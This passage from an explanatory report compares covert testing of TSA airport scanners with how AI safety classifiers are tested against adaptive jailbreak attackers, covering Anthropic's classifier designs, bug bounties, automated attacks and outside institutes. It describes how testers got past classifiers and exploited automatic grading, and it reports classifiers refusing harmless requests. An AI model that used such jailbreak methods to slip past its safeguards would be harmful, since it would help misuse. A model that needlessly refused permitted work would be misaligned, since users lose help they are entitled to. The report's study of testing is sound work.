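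The body scanners had a more serious problem, because the manufacturer could not develop the technology to meet either of the 2016 standards. TSA expanded its research and said it would continue to write standards regardless of what current machines could do. Such standards give manufacturers a target and help justify research spending, but an approved standard may describe a threat that no machine at any airport can reliably detect.

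Even when manufacturers can meet a standard, the slowest step determines how soon airports have detectors that meet it. For one trace detection standard, TSA had one manufacturer's software in airports after four years and the other's after seven. For body scanners, TSA approved a standard in January 2012, began installing machines that met it in October 2014 and finished in September 2017.

Software can shorten the wait for better detection if the hardware is good enough. A 2021 DHS OIG audit found that TSA's first 300 CT scanners for cabin bags needed an upgrade almost immediately after purchase. Defense Daily reports that the better detection software was already on the machines and that DHS let TSA switch it on in July 2020 after further testing.

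But a faster update can also cause problems at the checkpoint. In 2016 TSA installed new software on a limited number of body scanners in response to a specific threat, then stopped the rollout after testing how it affected operations. GAO found no record of how officials had weighed the security benefit against the cost and disruption.

The 2019 figures do not support a broad claim made in 2023 by Steve Karoly, a former TSA official who now works for a security company. He told Passenger Terminal Today that testing and deployment let TSA ensure its equipment meets "the latest and greatest known threats". TSA has updated some machines since 2019, and it expected the checked-bag fleet to reach the 2014 standard by September 2023, when that standard would be nine years old.

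### Which kind of ageing helps an attacker more?

An outdated standard usually helps an adaptive attacker more than a worn machine does. Suppose one machine in ten has deteriorated from 90 percent detection to 50 percent. An attacker who cannot tell which machines are affected faces an average detection rate of 86 percent. But if every machine detects a new explosive only half the time, an attacker who uses it faces a 50 percent detection rate at every airport. Worn machines are more useful to an attacker if the attacker has inside information or if poor maintenance is concentrated at recognisable airports.

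Upgrades also reach airports at different times. TSA generally starts with the largest airports, which have room for new equipment and handle the most passengers. Before 2017, TSA had no body scanners at 237 smaller airports. It then sent 141 scanners to some of them, partly because of covert test results and intelligence about a potential threat. In September 2018, only about half of the airports in the smallest category had a scanner.

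Starting with large airports protects the most people against an attacker who picks an airport at random, because the three largest categories of airport handle 98 percent of domestic passengers. But TSA officials told GAO they regard every airport as a possible entry point for a terrorist. On that assumption, a well-informed attacker would prefer an airport still waiting for the new machines. In February 2026 TSA told GAO that it considers risk in its initial plans, but that factors such as training, logistics and site readiness drive deployment. GAO's recommendation that TSA document how risk affects these decisions remains open.

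CT scanners for cabin bags will take the longest to install. Passenger Terminal Today reports that at a hearing in October 2023, the chairman of a House subcommittee complained that TSA did not expect to finish installing them until fiscal 2042. By April 2025, the expected date had slipped to 2043. If the scanners from the first large order are still in use then, they will be more than 20 years old.

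## What happens to the weaknesses that tests uncover?

TSA needs decades to replace its cabin-bag scanners, but it can fix some of the weaknesses found in covert tests much sooner by retraining officers or changing a procedure. First someone has to work out why the threat got through, and an office has to take charge of the repair. After the repair, testers should repeat the attack. Since at least 2008, auditors have criticised how TSA gets from a test to a repair.

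### Recommendations without a reply

Between September 2002 and June 2007, TSA's covert testers found weaknesses at airports of all sizes. They regularly briefed the head of the agency and wrote reports with recommendations. But according to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), TSA had no systematic way to ensure that managers considered each recommendation and recorded why they accepted or rejected it.

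Managers may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, such as the cost of the change or the long queues it would cause. If they don't write those reasons down, their successors can't tell whether they rejected the recommendation deliberately or overlooked it.

Gaps in the testers' records also made repairs harder. Officials told GAO that they did not record equipment failures because the test item might have been faulty, in which case the machine was right not to raise an alarm. That can happen, and TSA gave a similar explanation for the apparent scanner failures at Boston Logan. But testers can record a failure and note the doubt. Otherwise, nobody will notice when many failures involve the same model of machine.

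TSA also did not systematically collect information on what officers did right when they found a test item, so it could not spread good practices between airports. DHS and TSA agreed with GAO's recommendations.

### Nine weaknesses, none formally resolved

In 2015 TSA created the Security Vulnerability Management Process, which was supposed to draw on the whole agency to deal with systemic weaknesses. An office that finds a weakness submits it, and the officials who run the process assign another office to repair it. A year later, TSA's Inspection office made this its main way to get weaknesses repaired.

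By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses it had found through covert tests, and TSA had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO's 2019 audit. In some cases, the officials in charge took up to seven months just to name a responsible office. GAO attributed this partly to a lack of deadlines and milestones.

TSA may have reduced some of these weaknesses in other ways, such as extra training, without formally closing the case. Some of the weaknesses that Inspection submitted also had nothing to do with screening passengers or bags. But if the agency does not track a repair, its leaders cannot know whether anyone has made it. Seven months is also a long time to wait for an office to be made responsible for a weakness that an attacker could find in the meantime.

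TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, including one to set deadlines for the main steps. It had also begun to make one office, Inspection, responsible for all covert tests of screening. DHS later carried out GAO's priority recommendations on covert testing. These changes improve procedure, but they don't show how many of the nine weaknesses TSA has repaired. They also do little to help when a finding stalls at DHS, which oversees TSA, as apparently happened to one in 2025.

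### The end of the shoes-off rule

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. From 2006, TSA made passengers take their shoes off at checkpoints. It later exempted members of PreCheck, its programme for passengers it considers low-risk.

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule for other passengers on 8 July 2025. She expected much shorter waits and said new technology and several layers of security would keep standards high, according to Fox News' *Dem urges TSA to REVERSE 'shoes-on' policies*.

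The DHS inspector general's office was auditing checkpoints, partly through covert tests. Its report is classified, so the public knows its contents only from press accounts and politicians who cite them. On 27 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the report, that some of TSA's body scanners can't scan shoes. The auditors had reportedly concluded that Noem's policy change had inadvertently created a new vulnerability. Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy* quotes the passage.

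Other outlets made the problem sound bigger. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, which also relies on the Journal, refers to "most" scanners instead of "some". The direct quotation is better evidence, but neither version gives a number, so outsiders cannot tell how many airports the problem affects.

Official documents confirm less. Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office published her April 2026 letter to TSA in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. Citing the inspector general's office, Duckworth wrote that Inspector General Joseph Cuffari had sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rare type of notice for urgent problems, on 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the rule ended. The notice concerned a significant covert-test finding that required swift action. But Duckworth relied on the Journal for the claim that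 the finding was about shoes.

### Thirteen readers

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, based on Cuffari's correspondence. According to these letters, DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people: seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff and one person in the president's executive office. None of TSA's leaders was on the list. Anyone who wanted to share the finding more widely needed Noem's written permission.

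Cuffari wrote that this restriction, which DHS imposed on 18 September 2025, prevented his office from discussing the substance of the audit with TSA. He asked Noem to lift it because TSA would have to make any repairs. CBS News found that DHS did not lift it.

The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November. DHS and TSA had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to state formally whether they agreed with each recommendation and what they would do about it. On 4 March Cuffari wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, TSA's most senior official, that his office had received no such information, "written or oral". The recommendations were therefore "open and unresolved".

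Part of this account is hard to reconcile with McNeill's testimony. According to Duckworth's letter, McNeill told Congress under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. The restriction may have covered only one finding and she read the rest, or she may have received permission after all. If she read the whole report in November, secrecy alone does not explain why TSA had still not answered in March. The government shutdown does not explain the delay either, because it began in February, after the deadline had passed.

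### Did anyone repair the weakness?

Noem also testified under oath that DHS had already implemented "all of the recommendations". DHS and TSA spokespeople said the same and called the criticism misleading. According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, they said the new policy was based on careful risk assessments, some from previous administrations, and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests. The White House supported Noem.

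Noem's statement and Cuffari's can both be true, because "open and unresolved" was based on what the auditors had received, and TSA could have made repairs without telling them. But Cuffari had written in December, February and March to ask for a response, and the simplest reply would have been evidence of a repair.

The 1,000 tests are difficult to judge because the spokespeople reportedly gave neither the scenarios nor the miss rates. If testers repeat one scenario 1,000 times, they can estimate its detection rate to within about three percentage points. But tests of guns in bags don't measure how often threats hidden in shoes are caught.

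Relations between Cuffari and the department were already bad. In a letter to Congress dated 2 March, he accused DHS of systematically obstructing his work and listed 11 cases in which it had denied his staff access to information (attached to a letter from Senator Peters, 2026). Two of the cases involved TSA audits, but none involved the shoes audit. The letter makes it more plausible that DHS would stall an audit, but it may also mean that each side was quick to think the worst of the other.

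Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked that DHS let the inspector general brief members and that TSA tell them whether it had closed the gaps (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security*, 2026).

On 3 April Duckworth went further and demanded that TSA make passengers take their shoes off again until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. Duckworth and Thompson are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, but new covert tests would show whether the fix works without anyone having to trust either party.

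When Duckworth wrote her letter, passengers could still keep their shoes on and TSA had not yet given its formal response. Noem had left office the month before, and CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* described the recommended fixes as unresolved.

The issue then seems to have lost political attention. In *Hearing Report* (2026), the airport executives' association AAAE describes the July confirmation hearing for the nominee to head TSA. The report covers staffing, privatisation and technology but not the audit. In September, *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* (Hirasuna, 2026) reported that TSA was considering relaxing more of its rules.

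### When the rules change around a machine

If the press accounts are right, the shoes case shows how a detector can become inadequate without being changed. Shoes used to go through the X-ray machine with the bags, so the body scanner only had to screen passengers in socks. After the rule changed, it had to screen the shoes too. The scanner could still meet every requirement in its certificate while the checkpoint as a whole found fewer threats.

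A certificate also covers the operating procedure, so a new rule can lead airports to use a scanner in a way the laboratory did not test. It is not public whether TSA had tested its body scanners on passengers wearing shoes.

TSA's years of experience with PreCheck members who kept their shoes on are a poor guide to screening everyone else, because the agency had checked those members' backgrounds first. Noem's argument about layers of security depends on whether another layer checks shoes often enough to make up for what the scanner misses.

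A limited trial could have answered these questions before TSA changed the rule nationwide. The inspector general reported an urgent finding within seven weeks of the change, so two months of covert tests at a few airports might have revealed the problem.

### The case for secrecy

DHS had good reasons to keep the finding from the public. An adaptive attacker can use a published weakness immediately, while a repair takes time. Repairing body scanners may take years, as the unmet standards of 2016 suggest. GAO accepts the same reasoning. It delivered its 2019 audit as a classified report in January, and in April it published a version that omitted the detection rates and the specific weaknesses.

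One advantage of a short list of readers is that leaks are less likely. The results of both the 2015 and the 2017 covert tests reached the press. If each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 12 percent with 13 readers and 87 percent with 200.

But on the same assumption, adding five TSA officials to the 13 would have raised the chance of a leak only from 12 to 17 percent. A second invented example compares that added risk with the harm from a slow repair. Suppose officials can repair a weakness in three months if the right people know about it, and in two years if they don't.

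| Who knows of the weakness | Time to repair | Chance per month that an attacker learns of it | Chance that an attacker learns of it before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because officials publish it | 3 months | 30% | 66% |
| A few officials, including those who must repair it | 3 months | 2% | 6% |
| A few officials, but not those who must repair it | 24 months | 2% | 38% |

With these figures, secrecy is better than publication even when it delays the repair by 21 months. But an attacker is more than six times as likely to learn of the weakness in time if officials hide it from the people who must repair it.

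Secrecy probably offered less protection in the shoes case than in this example. Every passenger could see that the rule had changed, and an attacker might have guessed that the scanners had trouble with shoes. Once newspapers reported the finding, the restriction kept little from attackers, but it could still prevent auditors from discussing details with TSA.

### Telling the people who must act

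Officials have handled secret findings better before. The results of the 2017 covert tests stayed classified, but the inspector general briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. International Airport Review reported that TSA publicly said it agreed with the findings and was committed to carrying out the recommendations. The public learned that there was a problem and that TSA had accepted responsibility for it, but officials did not reveal how to exploit it. Similarly, in 2024 the European Commission restricted the C3 scanners without explaining the fault.

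Publicity can make officials act on a weakness they already know about. According to Defense Daily, Roth said the failures of 2015 were "not a surprise" to TSA. After the 95 percent figure leaked, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered major changes. According to Good Morning America, TSA opened a training academy for officers and changed its procedures to reduce queues. That November, Neffenger (2015) told Congress that TSA had a new approach to correct the immediate problems and keep them from recurring. The leak probably sped up these changes, but testers reportedly still got through most of the time in 2017.

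Inspectors general can create some of this pressure without a leak by publishing a summary of their findings. In October 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) reported that Cuffari's office had done this for TSA's facial recognition technology. A summary of a gap in threat detection would have to include less detail, because such a gap is more sensitive than poor data protection. The one-paragraph summary of the 2017 covert tests is a workable model.

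American law already limits a related kind of secrecy. The Secretary of Homeland Security may stop an audit, or deny the inspector general information, to protect national security. But according to Cuffari's letter of 2 March, the Secretary must then give the reasons in writing, and the inspector general must notify the president and Congress and say whether he agrees. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. If Congress required the same notice whenever a department withholds a finding from the agency that must act on it, lawmakers would know about the restriction without learning the finding.

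## How are AI safety classifiers tested against attackers who adapt?

TSA keeps its detection rates secret, but developers of AI safety classifiers sometimes publish theirs, along with the number of hours testers spent trying to break the system. Some of the most detailed results come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic designs and pays for most of these tests itself, so its results warrant some caution.

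Safety classifiers mainly defend against jailbreaks, ways of prompting an AI model that get it to do something its developer wants it to refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for only one question would help them much less.

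### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons that forbids purifying restricted chemicals but allows explaining school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes many questions and answers, some that the rules forbid and some that they allow. Software translates and rewords them and adds versions modelled on known jailbreaks. The researchers then train another language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If a new danger comes up, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

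The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the user's request before Claude answered. The other read the answer while Claude was writing it and repeatedly estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Chatbot users expect text to appear immediately, so waiting for the complete answer before checking it would have been impractical.

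*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later design, which has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing. It adds almost no computation, so it can run on every conversation. In a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5 percent to the second stage, a separate classifier that checks the question and answer together. The first stage can have many false alarms because an alarm only leads to a closer look, as with bags at an airport. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for high-risk topics such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts.

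The two stages work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers did.

### Misses, refusals and cost

The main measures of a classifier match those of a threat detector. A miss is a harmful request that gets a harmful answer, and AI researchers usually call the miss rate the attack success rate. A false alarm is a harmless request that the system refuses. Developers also measure how much computation the classifier adds, which corresponds to throughput at an airport.

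Anthropic's researchers set their first prototype to catch as much as possible, and it refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusal rate and increased computation by 23.7 percent. The two-stage system of 2026 refused 0.05 percent of traffic.

However, the average doesn't show who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher may run into the classifier often while most users never see it.

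Misses are also harder to define than at a checkpoint, where a bomb either gets through or doesn't, because an answer can be partly useful. Anthropic's researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the key information in them. Another model then measured how much of that information appeared in the answer under test. In the main tests, the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from the model without safeguards.

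### Tests on a fixed set of prompts

For a static test, researchers collect harmful prompts in advance, run them through the system and count how many succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports such a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 86 percent of them succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent when the improved classifiers were added.

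This test has much in common with laboratory certification. The researchers compared several defences on the same prompts. They chose thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in their collection while keeping false refusals below set limits, much as manufacturers could tune a scanner on the standard bags. To make the test harder, they set aside 5,681 prompts built with methods they had not used to expand the training data.

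With that many prompts, chance has little effect on the result. But 4.4 percent is an average over attacks the researchers chose, and an adaptive attacker needs only one that works. The researchers checked their own collection for such an attack and found no single rewriting method that got answers to all ten test questions.

Fixed collections also go out of date, because they often consist of prompts that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

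### Paying people to break the classifier

Before it published the 2025 results, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the prototype, a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, received 800 applications. Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics and experienced red teamers, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Their task was to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, and partial successes earned less. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

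Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The participants submitted 113 reports, and none got answers to all ten questions, even when the answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, though the figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. If every hour of searching had the same small chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would show, with 95 percent confidence, that one takes at least 1,600 hours on average to find. This assumption favours the defence, because people learn as they go and a specialist may be far quicker than the average participant.

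Participants had the advantage of knowing how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report after learning which of their answers had passed. But the system they attacked was too strict for Anthropic to sell. They were also paid once they reached half the detail of an unguarded answer, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

The bounty also exposed two problems outside the classifier. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading, and the researchers believe the answers were less useful than their scores indicated. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the staff found that a programming error had let some text through after the classifier raised an alarm. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, just as a certification test doesn't cover what happens to a bag after the alarm.

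The researchers later reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. With only Claude's ordinary safety training, 14 percent succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. An improved set of classifiers did better still and refused only about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic. But nobody in the programme had attacked the improved set, and rerunning stored prompts from an adaptive test against a new classifier is a static test.

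### A public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question to get past the system. In one week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it, which took an estimated 3,700 hours.

No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another jailbreak to be borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

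Finding one or two universal jailbreaks in 3,700 hours is consistent with finding none in the earlier 4,720, so the classifiers had not necessarily got worse by the time of the public challenge. But the challenge shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have reported finding none, as it had before.

Reporting participants' combined hours can also make a defence sound stronger than it is, because a single attacker doesn't have to match that total. The 339 participants spent an average of 11 hours each. The time a successful participant took is a more useful measure of the effort a single attacker needs.

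### Counting attempts per weakness

Cunningham and colleagues report the number of attempts and the time that successful testers needed. They compared four systems in further bounty programmes, each with eight questions about weapons. They counted a weakness as high-risk if the same attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The first row of the table shows their version of the older design.

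| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
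| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found only one weakness in the final system. If that system were no better than the oldest, they would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found eight weaknesses in nearly a million attempts. If these systems were no better than the oldest, a result this favourable would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Anthropic also changed the payments and the questions between rounds, so the later programmes may have been harder or easier.

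These rates measure how much searching it takes to find a serious weakness. They are not miss rates, because most attempts are steps in a search, and a tester may send hundreds of prompts before finding one approach that works on several questions.

On the oldest system, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. They reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found a single weakness, the most serious one known in that system. One person found it in 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions.

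A bounty tests a defence only against the people who take part. According to a footnote, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Letting software do the searching

In automated adaptive testing, software attacks a defence repeatedly, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. Sharma's group uses automated attacks mainly to produce training examples. Nasr's group used them to test other people's defences, and argues that a convincing test must give the attacker knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power.

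Software can search for attacks for longer than a person can, but skilled humans often succeed where automated attacks fail, so Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed prompts succeeded in none.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about a commercial AI system. The researchers attacked each defence separately, while a developer normally combines several. They also tested only whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how difficult that was. A defence can therefore fail Nasr's test and still stop nearly everyone who attacks it in practice. Anthropic does measure difficulty, as the number of attempts or hours per weakness.

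### Outside institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards for several developers and advises them on how to test their own. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. Its follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The institute wrote the follow-up because developers may have plenty of test results but not know how those results should affect the decision to release a model.

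If testers need 30 hours to find a jailbreak, a developer deciding whether to release the model still has to estimate how many people want to misuse it, how many of them would give up before 30 hours, and how much harm the rest could do. Testers can measure the effort, but the developer's estimates are as hard to check as the forecasts about attackers used to set an airport detection standard.

UK AISI doesn't certify models. When the institute began testing, it did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and it planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024). UK AISI says that outside developments, including the discovery of new ways around safeguards, matter in deciding when to test. This implies that a result can go out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

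According to Raconteur, AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and produced more than 62,000 harmful results. Only about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, but every model proved vulnerable. That vulnerability matters more than the low success rate when an attacker can easily try again.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. If Fable's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports in the system card, which describes the tests of a new model, that Fable 5 therefore performs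 about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill.

This arrangement depends heavily on the classifiers. The public and restricted products differ almost entirely in their safeguards, so a universal jailbreak would give any user much of what Anthropic reserves for organisations it trusts.

SC Media summarises the tests in the system card:

- A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. It did produce two that worked on specific, simpler tasks.
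- A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.
- 10a Labs, an outside company, spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Fable's safeguards placed on Opus 4.8, and failed.

The US government, AISI and private companies also took part in tests before the release. Anthropic reports that the testers, including its own staff, spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The company concluded that the cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

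By 12 June, three days after the release, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of the safeguards. It placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same.

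Anthropic argues that this was a minor jailbreak. It had set its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that an attacker who got slightly past the threshold would still not reach anything dangerous. In its view, the Amazon researchers got only as far as this margin. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

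### What counts as a serious jailbreak?

The company and the government had no common scale for judging the report. The lack of one also caused a smaller dispute soon after the launch. An AI researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had bypassed only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers.

In July the company published a draft scale of jailbreak severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

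The first score depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This makes sense as a measure of harm, but the reported severity of jailbreaks can fall while the classifier stays just as easy to break. Readers would need both figures to judge how well the classifier works.

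### The case for an imperfect defence

Anthropic does not promise an unbreakable classifier and thinks one is probably impossible. It argues that imperfect classifiers are still worth using because they make successful attacks slow and expensive, other safeguards limit the damage, and it can retrain a classifier when someone finds a way past it.

The bounty results support the point about the effort an attack takes, at least for amateurs. An attack can also make the answer it obtains worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks similar to ones that had worked against the older classifiers and measured how well Claude answered difficult science questions under each. Its score dropped from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

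Real attackers also lack some of the help testers get. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and riskier.

Searching for a jailbreak is also noticeable. If a system refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests can expect at most one refusal. Someone who sets off the classifier 20 times in an afternoon stands out, and the developer can investigate. But some honest users set off more false alarms than others. A biologist or a security engineer may set off the classifier just as often, especially if it has a wide safety margin, so the developer would have to rule out many innocent people.

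The argument that jailbreaks take too much effort is weakest against well-funded groups. Needing thirty hours of skilled work may stop a curious teenager, but a criminal organisation or a government can easily supply it. Only the first person has to do that work, since anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public. The defence therefore depends on how quickly the developer hears about a jailbreak and repairs the classifier.

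The Amazon case shows that a repair can be quick. Within 18 days of the export controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure comes from testing a known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block variants designed to get past it. The repair also caused more false alarms on routine programming work. Because the model was offline for nearly all of those 18 days, the case doesn't show how much harm attackers could do while a developer works on a repair.

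Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty for jailbreaks of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Unlike a pre-release test, it keeps producing evidence after attackers have had time to study the product.

### Fewer false alarms, and newer models

Fable 5's wide safety margin annoyed many users. Just after the launch, a reporter found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since updated its biology classifier, which now flags far fewer harmless requests.

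Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic gave it an even wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. If both statements are right, the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since a wider margin alone would have produced more false alarms. The company expects programmers to see about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session than with the previous safeguards. Kelly, who quotes this figure on a software company's blog, also describes it as 60 percent fewer false positives. But interruptions include correct blocks, so their number would also fall if the classifier missed more attacks.

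When a company sells one model with two levels of safeguards, testers can measure how much the safeguards worsen results for honest users, because any difference between the two versions on harmless work must come from the safeguards or from chance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results, where the company attributes a 5.1-point gap on a programming test to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A refusal rate would not reveal this loss, because the user still gets an answer, only a worse one.

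Anthropic also changed how it reports attacks. For Fable 5, it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its draft scale. The second statement does not rule out jailbreaks at any lower level, including high severity, so readers cannot use the two statements to compare the models.

The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November 2026 and are again one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology on the public version. Organisations that work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, which Anthropic recently expanded. This reduces the harm from false alarms for people the company has checked,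 without loosening the classifiers for everyone else. It also moves part of the risk from the classifier to the check on applicants, which bounty hunters do not test.

Hours of testing on Fable 5 cannot simply count towards Fable 5.2. Even if the classifiers had stayed the same, a more capable model could give a more dangerous answer to the same jailbreak.

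## Which lessons from airports carry over to AI classifiers, and which do not?

Airport scanners also need new tests when their software changes. Airports have had decades to learn such lessons about testing, but AI developers more often look to banks for a model. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The parallels with airport security in this report are inferences from the two records.

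### Naming exactly what passed

A scanner's certified configuration corresponds closely to an AI model together with its classifiers, their thresholds and the system's response to an alarm, such as a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a test result for that model means little unless readers know which safeguards the testers faced.

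Changes made after testing are harder to detect in AI classifiers than in airport scanners. ECAC publishes the software version of each scanner it lists, so an airport can compare it with the version on its own machine. An AI developer can change a threshold overnight on its own servers, and users cannot tell that the system is no longer the one that testers attacked. Developers could fix most of this with little effort by publishing a version number for each set of safeguards and the date of every change.

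AI companies may change their safeguards too often for anyone to run a full bounty each time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses each company as a whole instead of a single model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release. In 1998, the National Research Council's panel similarly wanted outside auditors to check how manufacturers handled changes to their scanners. Such reviews can catch careless changes between tests, but they do not produce a miss rate for any particular configuration.

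### The worst category

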